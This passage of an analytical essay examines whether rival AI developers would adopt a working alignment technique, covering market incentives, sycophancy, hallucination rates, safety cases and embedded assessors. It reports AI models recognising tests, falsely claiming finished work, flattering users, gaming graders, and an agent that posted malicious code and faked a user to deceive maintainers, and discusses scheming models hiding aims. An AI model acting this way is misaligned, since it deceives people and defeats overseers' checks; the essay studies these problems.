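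These estimates are guesses about one partial technique. A complete solution would make AI far more useful, so it could speed up investment much more. But no one would need more time to solve alignment, though governments would still need time to write rules and rivals to adopt the solution.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that solving legible safety problems could have little value or even do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or lies in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains open, so solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai thinks researchers should concentrate on making illegible problems more legible.

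Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints as one such problem. By that account, leaders may not see the adoption problem itself, and could take the discovery of a solution as permission to go ahead without asking whether everyone will use it.

Dai also reports Christiano's counterargument that researchers often have to solve a legible problem before they can work on an obscure one. For instance, aligning today's models may teach them how to align models that people can no longer supervise. Dai doubts this is the best route and asks whether even more obscure problems deserve the effort.

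Other commenters questioned the assumption that leaders would wait. One noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders deploy systems with obvious problems anyway, solving those problems makes the deployed systems safer without bringing deployment forward by much.

Dai and Aschenbrenner both assume that leaders will hold back a visibly unsafe system, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. If the assumption is right, developers have a strong reason to adopt a known solution, and Dai's worry applies to any problems the solution leaves unsolved. If it is wrong, both arguments are much weaker, and adoption again depends on how much developers must give up to use the technique.

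### A cost that research cannot remove

Research may be unable to remove all the trade-offs that safety requires. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay once and then have an aligned system. He expects some trade-offs to last, many of them involving assurance, which means knowing that a system is safe. A developer may have to slow down even an aligned system to be sure it is safe.

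Human oversight is the clearest example. An AI might take milliseconds to act on a result that an organisation would take weeks to discuss. Suppose an AI needs nine days for a project and people need one day to review it, so the review takes up 10 per cent of the total time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster and the review still takes a day, that share rises to 92 per cent. A rival that skips the review now finishes about 12 times as fast, even though the developer is no more careful than before. Christiano similarly concludes that an efficient system can require only negligible human labour in the long run.

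A known solution might avoid this problem if the technique let people trust a system without reviewing its work, or let other aligned systems do the reviewing. A technique that worked only under constant human supervision would become less competitive with each generation of systems, even if it was cheap at first.

Society could also accept the remaining burden of safety. Carlsmith points out that people can give up some of the benefits of AI for the sake of safety, or look for ways to get them without building superintelligent agents. A burden that research cannot remove may still be too small to prevent adoption. If it left a lone adopter in the two-developer game with a 45 per cent chance of winning, every developer that put the danger at 10 per cent or more would accept it voluntarily, and only the more sceptical developers would need an agreement or a law.

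## Which parts of alignment the market rewards

If customers paid enough extra for aligned systems, an alignment solution would have a negative tax, and even a developer that expected no catastrophe would want it. But customers can pay extra only for what they can detect. User-visible alignment is the good behaviour that customers can notice and reward in ordinary use. Companies have a commercial reason to provide it even if they do not care about the rest of alignment.

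### Who notices a failure, and when

| Failure | Who can notice it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | Any user | At once |
| Disobeyed instructions | The user who gave them | Usually on reading the result |
| Made-up facts | Someone who knows the subject or checks | After checking, or never |
| Flattery | Often a bystander before the user | After days or weeks, if at all |
| Faked test results | An engineer who reruns the tests | Perhaps months later, when the software fails |
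| Hidden aims that show only when stakes are high | Perhaps researchers who inspect the system | Perhaps only after it has acted |

A lawyer who looks up a court case that an AI invented will quickly find the error, but a student who copies the case into an essay may never learn of it. Flattery is an unusual failure because users may notice it and like it, so the market can reward it. Hidden aims are the hardest to detect. A system that planned to seize power would have good reason to be polite, accurate and obedient until it could do so, and its customers would see nothing wrong.

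### Two ideas from economics

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether the car needed it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to search its software for security holes, and the agent reports that there are none. If nobody breaks in for a year, the agent may have done a thorough search, or it may have skipped half the code and been lucky. The company can't tell which, so it will find it hard to pay more for a thorough agent.

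The other idea comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several duties, some much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can then be better than a bonus, because a bonus for the measured duty draws effort away from the unmeasured one. A school that pays teachers according to test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less attention to curiosity. An employer can choose to pay a fixed salary, but a frontier developer has no similar protection because its customers will keep rewarding what they can see.

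A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of work between visible behaviour, v, and hidden behaviour, h, and earns

a√v + b√h

where a and b are the rewards for each, and the square roots mean that further work on either brings smaller and smaller gains. The developer earns most when v/h = (a/b)². If the rewards are equal, it divides its work equally. If visible behaviour earns twice as much, it gets 80 per cent of the work, and if hidden behaviour earns nothing, it gets no work at all.

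Published rankings of AI models create incentives of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, gives 10 per cent of the weight in its main index to answering factual questions correctly and 5 per cent to not guessing when the model doesn't know. At that two-to-one ratio, a developer in the simplified model would put four times as much work into knowledge as into admitting ignorance. None of the nine tests in the index is designed to find hidden aims.

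### The case that markets do reward alignment

Training from human feedback is the best example so far of an alignment technique that spread without a law or an agreement. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in which people trained simulated robots and game-playing systems by choosing between short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT in early 2022 and to ChatGPT that November. Within about a year, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released chatbots trained in a similar way. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

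Reinforcement learning from human feedback was public for five years before most of the industry adopted it. Companies wanted it once ChatGPT had shown that many people would use a model that answered questions politely and followed their instructions. This is a stronger precedent for techniques whose benefits customers notice immediately than for techniques that mainly prevent a rare disaster.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. One AI holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage, and another AI scores the results. Developers can then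 work to lower the score, as they would with any other engineering target.

The scores did improve. Jan Leike of Anthropic, whose post *Alignment is not solved* is Rinehart's main source, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's flattery scores, where lower is better, were about 0.007 for Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 0.04 for the older Claude Opus 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

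Some of the improvement might come from models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic scenarios in response. Leike thinks the effect is small. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better.

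The scores are much weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI sells to the same customers as the others. If customer demand had driven the progress, xAI should have faced it too. Differences in the companies' own priorities explain the pattern better. Rinehart also concedes that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

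Audits can still strengthen the market's incentives by making hidden faults measurable, but they work least well on faults that are hard to find. In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI auditor look for it. Tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often didn't help the auditor, because it used them too little or could not separate useful evidence from noise or work out what the evidence meant. Tools for looking inside the models helped mainly with the easier cases.

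### Customers who liked the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this happened partly because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals already used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

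A small number of users tried the new version before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

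The quick reversal is some evidence that public embarrassment can correct a fault that ordinary sales signals encourage. But this flattery was extreme enough for people to notice within a weekend, and a milder version that pleased users in the same trial might have stayed. OpenAI said it had mostly used its tests for harder-to-see faults, such as made-up facts and deception, to track progress, while its tests for misuse could stop a launch. It promised to let behaviour problems stop launches too.

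That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, prompting a user backlash (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

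Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27 per cent) of 1,482 sampled posts from the campaign to save the model. Others had built their work around GPT-4o, and many resented losing the right to choose.

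These people were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. People who post in a campaign may also differ from most customers. Still, OpenAI learned that some subscribers could care more about a model's manner than its ability. A developer might lose such subscribers if its alignment technique made a model less agreeable, even if the technique also made the model more honest.

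OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite their demand. Supporters were still campaigning in October, and one had proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could keep it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI also faced pressure from outside the market. In June, 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on flattery, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

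### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that presents a guess as knowledge has an alignment fault as well as a knowledge gap. Artificial Analysis measures this with questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer. The figures below come from its articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last column shows Artificial Analysis' overall index, on which higher scores are better.

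| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50% | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 62 |

Google's results show that a leading developer can make a model that rarely guesses, but the market has not forced the others to follow. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than its predecessor, yet it ranks second overall, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the index counts each percentage point equally, cutting Astra's guessing rate from 59 to 4 per cent would add about 2.75 points to its score, minus any points lost by giving up lucky guesses. That is a real reward, but it is smaller than the 5 points OpenAI gained with its latest upgrade, even as guessing became more common.

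Guessing less does not seem to put users off. In the week before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, the two Gemini models tied for first place on Arena, a website where people compare answers and vote without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), lists their scores as 1,526 and 1,522. But Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 1,507 despite guessing half the time, so the votes don't show that users reward models for admitting what they don't know. Voters may not check the facts in an answer, and they may like the Gemini models for other reasons.

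### High scores and real help

Christiano has become a critic of training from human feedback. In November 2026 he warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. He and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued there that training encourages an AI to get a high score on its task, which is different from helping people, and that AIs are learning to game the scoring (summarised in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

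Christiano's example came from a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, it created a fake user to persuade them that the code was acceptable. A customer who checked only whether the agent had completed its task might have been satisfied. The maintainers it deceived were not customers, so their dissatisfaction would not have lost the developer a sale.

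Customers can sometimes tell when a model is aiming for a high score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative because the model, though it solved very hard problems, struggled to understand what users wanted. It also seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Altman promised to prioritize making the next models nicer to work with, as one would expect when customers notice a fault. But Astra scored 37.6 per cent for alignment on one outside test, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who thinks the model is misaligned, concluded that such measures are poor. A developer that relied on this test would have missed what its users disliked.

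### Do agents make hidden faults expensive?

Defenders of the market can answer that chatbots are a misleading guide to the future. Chatbot users may enjoy flattery, but a business that gives an agent a week's work loses money if the agent lies about the result. As companies hand over more work, they will probably pay more for agents they can trust, including for behavior they can't check every day.

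Agents' current faults give this argument some support. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and didn't report what had gone wrong. The researcher would think a project was going well and later discover that much less had been done than it seemed. These faults make agents less valuable for commercial work and AI research, so developers have good reason to fix them. The researcher gives a 70 per cent chance that the faults will be greatly reduced within a year, and 45 per cent that they will almost disappear.

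That forecast applies to work about as difficult as the tasks the researcher gave the models. The researcher thinks similar faults will very probably persist in work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual problems on which experts disagree. Businesses can use a second AI to review the first one's work, which helps, but the researcher found that reviewers were sometimes fooled. Some agents that cheated had accomplished less than others but looked better to the reviewer. This is one person's experience of unusually demanding work, and it does not show how much money ordinary businesses lose. But it suggests that an agent's customers can face the same problem as the driver with the repaired car.

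Rare failures are harder still for customers to punish. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, and a business gives it 100,000 tasks a year. The business has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a disaster in any one year, so the agent will almost certainly seem safe to it. If the developer has 10,000 such customers, there will be about 100 disasters a year. Published incidents could warn the other customers, and insurers or auditors could use them to put a price on the risk. But this works only for failures that happen often enough to count and that leave people able to record them. An AI that waits for one decisive opportunity to do harm would produce no earlier incidents for customers, insurers or auditors to learn from.

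### Would one technique fix both kinds of fault?

If the same technique removed both visible and hidden faults, customers who paid for an agent that stopped faking its results would also get protection against takeover, without needing to see the hidden faults. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues offer some hope of this, since training Claude to give good ethical advice improved its behaviour well beyond the situations in the training. Leike is also encouraged by how well simple interventions have worked, although only on models that are not yet superhuman.

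Redwood Research describes several ways companies might fix the faults that hurt sales, which differ greatly in how much they would help with hidden faults. A company could collect better data for work that is easy to check, or train models against easily measured targets. Either could make a product much better without improving the model's conduct where nobody can check. Methods that help people supervise somewhat harder work would help with part of the problem. Methods that make good behaviour carry over to new situations might solve most of it if the AI was not already scheming, but would do much less if it was.

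Commercial fixes could even make hidden faults worse. A developer that keeps changing its training until customers stop complaining will favour models that behave well in use, but a scheming model would do that too. Redwood Research also warns that companies may train agents on real customers' work to make them more useful. Such training could reward an agent for cheating that nobody ever discovers, and so teach it to care about avoiding discovery over long periods.

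In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that using better scoring to fix the ways models cheat would help for only a few more generations. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A known solution would by definition do better, but it would still have to compete for money with cheaper fixes.

Suppose customers would pay a developer $100 million more for an agent without visible faults. The full solution costs $60 million and removes every fault, so it brings a profit of $40 million. A patch costs $10 million and removes nine-tenths of the faults that customers notice. If the patch earns $90 million, its profit is $80 million. A developer interested only in profit would choose the patch, even though the full solution would pay for itself. After adopting the patch, the developer would have to spend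 another $60 million on the full solution to earn the last $10 million.

The full solution can become more profitable if patches don't carry over from one kind of work to another. If the developer needed six patches at $10 million each to earn the same $90 million, its profit would fall to $30 million, less than it would make with the full solution. The market is therefore most likely to deliver a complete solution if cheap fixes keep failing in ways customers can see.

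## Whether rivals would agree that a technique works

The thought experiment assumes that the technique works, but a developer deciding whether to adopt it would have to judge that from evidence. It would also have to judge whether its own systems need the technique and whether rivals who say they use it really do. A company might agree that the technique works but consider its current models harmless without it. Or it might agree that its models need the technique but still hold back because it suspects a rival of falsely claiming to use it.

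| Judgement | Evidence that would settle it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The technique works | Systems built with it stay aligned where other systems go wrong, even when they believe nobody is watching | Researchers who can retrain a frontier model |
| It is needed | Systems built without it pursue aims of their own, or soon will | Each developer on its own models, and outsiders if developers report failures |
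| A rival is using it | Training code, data and records for every system that needs it, including systems the rival never sells | Someone inside the rival company |

An incident can suddenly change a company's view of whether it needs better alignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring. The incident showed that the existing measures were inadequate, but not that any particular technique was necessary. A company that fixes each fault as it appears can still believe that it doesn't need a complete solution.

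### Why passing a test proves little

An aligned model behaves well in a test because it is trying to do what its developers want. A misaligned model may behave just as well because it has noticed the test. How much a good result should change a researcher's mind depends on how differently the two would perform:

odds of alignment after the test = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

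Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model would pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50 to 91 per cent. If a misaligned model can usually recognise the test and would pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51 per cent. Twenty passes would raise it to about 70 per cent if the tests were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

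Some testers therefore measure how well models recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant at a frontier AI lab and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They also examined whether the models could distinguish such tests from real use, and how inclined they were to do so. Finding no sabotage is stronger evidence if the model could not tell that it was being tested.

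If models trained without a technique against hidden misalignment pass the same tests as models trained with it, an experiment will show no difference between the two groups, however well the technique works. Researchers can get round this by giving models hidden faults, applying the technique to half of them, and asking a separate team to look for the faults without knowing which models received the technique. That would be good evidence, but planted faults may be easier to remove than faults that arise during training. In Anthropic's AuditBench experiments, auditors also sometimes missed planted faults even when they had tools that revealed them.

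The result might not hold for stronger systems either. A technique that works on every 2026 model could fail on a model that understands its own training better, and nobody can test this until such a model exists. OpenAI's long-task model is a small example, since its persistence gave it more opportunities to do something undesirable.

Aschenbrenner expected in 2023 that the evidence would remain fairly ambiguous by default. Developers would then have to choose between gambling on a superhuman system and blocking one that might be safe, perhaps while a competitor was catching up. His argument concerned methods that researchers improve as they go, but it also applies to a technique that works, because developers could be just as unsure about it until the systems it is meant for exist.

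Evidence can be ambiguous even about the speed of AI research, which should be easier to measure than hidden aims. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI had accelerated work at Anthropic. It saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Changing one assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks moved the benchmark-based part of the estimate anywhere from 1.1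 to 2.9.

### How many people could check the argument

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar asked whether the United States should merge its AGI projects into one. A commenter argued for fewer projects because a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic, even if others were aligned. Davidson replied that one good project might also rescue the rest, for instance by finding and sharing an alignment solution. That project could even prove to the world that its AI was aligned, and gain an economic advantage if others could not do the same.

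The commenter doubted that such a proof would sway many people, because the technical argument would be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, and "maybe zero", could verify it. Davidson answered that few people can verify most safety cases, and that many more defer to those who can. In this case, they might defer to a government AI safety institute or a regulator.

Davidson is right that most people don't need to understand the technique, just as passengers board aircraft without being able to check the wings. Five hundred people who understand it would be plenty, since the United States has only a few frontier developers and each needs only a handful of experts whom its leaders trust. But if nobody understands the technique, developers have no competent person to defer to. That could happen if an AI invents it. Aschenbrenner imagined a model that designs its own successor and offers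 an alignment method too complex for people to assess. Asking the model whether the method works would not help, because people could not tell whether it was answering honestly.

Deference also works only if rivals defer to the same people. An AI company can listen to whichever expert doubts the technique, whereas airlines cannot choose their regulator. Davidson and the commenter agreed more than this dispute suggests. The commenter thought that if an alignment solution were shared, there was a 75 per cent chance it would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but had become less optimistic that companies would share such valuable knowledge.

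A rival can best check a published technique by trying it on its own models, without relying on the inventor's word. Few other organizations can run such tests. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its worst-case tests of an open model, it asked them to review the method instead of repeating the work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major labs. The people best able to check a technique are therefore mostly the inventor's competitors.

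### What each company wants to be true

A company that invents an alignment technique gains prestige, and perhaps customers, if the technique becomes the industry standard. It also gains time if its rivals slow down to adopt something it already uses. Rivals could therefore reasonably suspect the company of exaggerating how well the technique works, even if it were sincere.

A rival that would lose by adopting the technique has the opposite interest. The two-developer game shows that this matters even for a company that reads the evidence impartially. Let w be the chance that the technique works, and assume that if it fails, the danger p stays the same. If the rival skips the technique, a developer that adopts it can expect

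q(1 − (1 − w)p)

and one that skips it can expect (1 − p)/2, as before. With p = 0.5, a company whose chance of winning would fall to 40 per cent should adopt if it thinks the technique has at least a 25 per cent chance of working. A company whose chance would fall to 30 per cent should demand at least 67 per cent. If both put the figure at 50 per cent, one adopts and the other refuses, though they agree completely about the evidence.

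Bias would widen disagreement between rivals over whether a technique works. People tend to question evidence more closely when they dislike the conclusion it supports, and ambiguous evidence gives them plenty to question. A company reluctant to adopt a technique could keep asking for one more experiment on a larger model. Each request might be scientifically reasonable, which would make it very hard for outsiders to tell caution from deliberate delay.

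A company can also choose which accurate statement to publish. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was consistent with its estimate, but it would have given readers a different impression from METR's wording.

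### Safety cases

Developers can narrow disagreements about whether a technique works by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. A safety case divides a claim that is too large to judge into smaller claims that different experts can check, and a sceptic has to say which of them is wrong.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research is examining four such claims at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claims support one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, clean results from tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence, because a model that schemed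 carefully would produce them too.

Safety cases of this kind are still mostly a goal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability. AI developers may therefore have to write a new argument for each level, whereas aircraft engineers can reuse much of the argument for one aircraft in the next.

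METR (2026) reviewed a section of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then revised its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with it. A rival reading only the public documents would have had less evidence than METR and would have had to decide how far to trust METR.

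### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models in simulated settings. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter. In a test of how often models make up facts, OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes.

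Anthropic's praise of o3 is more convincing than the same praise from OpenAI would have been, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. A rival that confirmed a technique works would be believable for the same reason. The exercise also showed that two competitors could publish faults in each other's models without ending the arrangement.

The comparison did not answer the harder questions. The companies compared finished models, so neither learned exactly which training method had produced a good or bad result. Each company had also developed its tests largely on its own models, which made exact comparisons unreliable. Neither could test the systems the other was using privately, so a company that aligned its products but not its internal research system would have passed.

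### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can see more when they work inside a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR is the closest thing so far to an assessor that several rivals accept, though the study did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

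In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with access like that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a substitute for publishing everything. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so the assessors review the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions with the public. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, talk to employees and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. A promise to use a known alignment technique would be the kind of commitment they could verify.

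OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

These assessors differ in what they may publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) report the terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

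| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and researchers, for a team of six over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
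| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Released models only; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

These terms improve on earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to review and approve outside assessors' publications. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can now at least tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions.

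The remaining limits are serious for a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI is using an alignment technique. Adoption has to cover internal models, and Transluce will examine at least one of these but can't publish its results on it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, yet employees are the most likely to mention that a team skipped a step to meet a deadline. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a wary rival would probably take the refusal as a bad sign.

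NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed because Sam Altman had promised outsiders employee-level access. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable and that OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they help OpenAI's directors but not its competitors.

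Rivals must also believe the assessor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. For agreement between rivals, closeness to one company matters more than lack of authority, because the other companies might discount a favourable report. An assessor does not need the power to make a company use a technique in order to report that the company uses it. METR's work at several companies partly answers the worry about closeness, but a critic could reply that METR is then close to all of them.

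Funding raises similar doubts. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, but would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

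### Proving use without giving away secrets

To prove that it uses a technique, a developer would have to show how it trains its models. The relevant records also reveal how much computing power it has, what data it uses and which new methods improve its models. These details are secret, even though the technique in this case is already public.

METR's study of research speed shows how severe this conflict can be. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

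This kind of secrecy can serve safety as well as profit. If Anthropic had published a method that doubled the speed of its research, its rivals might have moved faster too. But a company could give the same justification to hide a broken promise, and readers can't tell whether it is doing so.

An assessor could instead publish a short verdict on a list of agreed questions: whether the developer used the technique on each large training run, whether it applied the whole method, and whether it changed the model afterwards in a way that might undo the effect. To make tampering harder, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its training code before each run. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the code but changes completely if anyone alters a line. The assessor would later check that the code on file matched the fingerprint, which would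 show that nobody had rewritten the file. The assessor would still need computing records to confirm that the company had run this code and had not trained another model elsewhere.

Spot checks would save work, but they could easily miss a company that rarely skips the technique. If an assessor inspects a random tenth of a company's training runs, a company that skips the technique on 20 runs has an 88 per cent chance of being caught, while one that skips it once has a 10 per cent chance. That one run might produce the company's most powerful model, so the assessor should inspect every run above a certain size and sample the rest.

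Assessors' reports also have to reach rivals in time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it means rivals find out later. A firm can keep a lead that it built in secret, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An assessor who found that a company had dropped the technique would need to tell its competitors within weeks, perhaps without publishing anything.

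One assessor working at both companies could privately tell each whether the other was still using the technique. METR already has staff or assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest candidates for this arrangement, but both would have to let it share that information. If they did, promises that depend on "strong evidence" about rivals would become easier to apply. The arrangement would be much harder between rival states, since each would have to admit an assessor that the other trusted.

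## Why a cheap and working technique might still go unused

Rival developers could agree that an alignment technique works and costs little, and some might still fail to use it. Sceptics about adoption point out that a company consists of teams with deadlines, habits and their own views of which risks matter, so it can neglect a precaution that nobody in it opposes.

### Pressure and inconvenience

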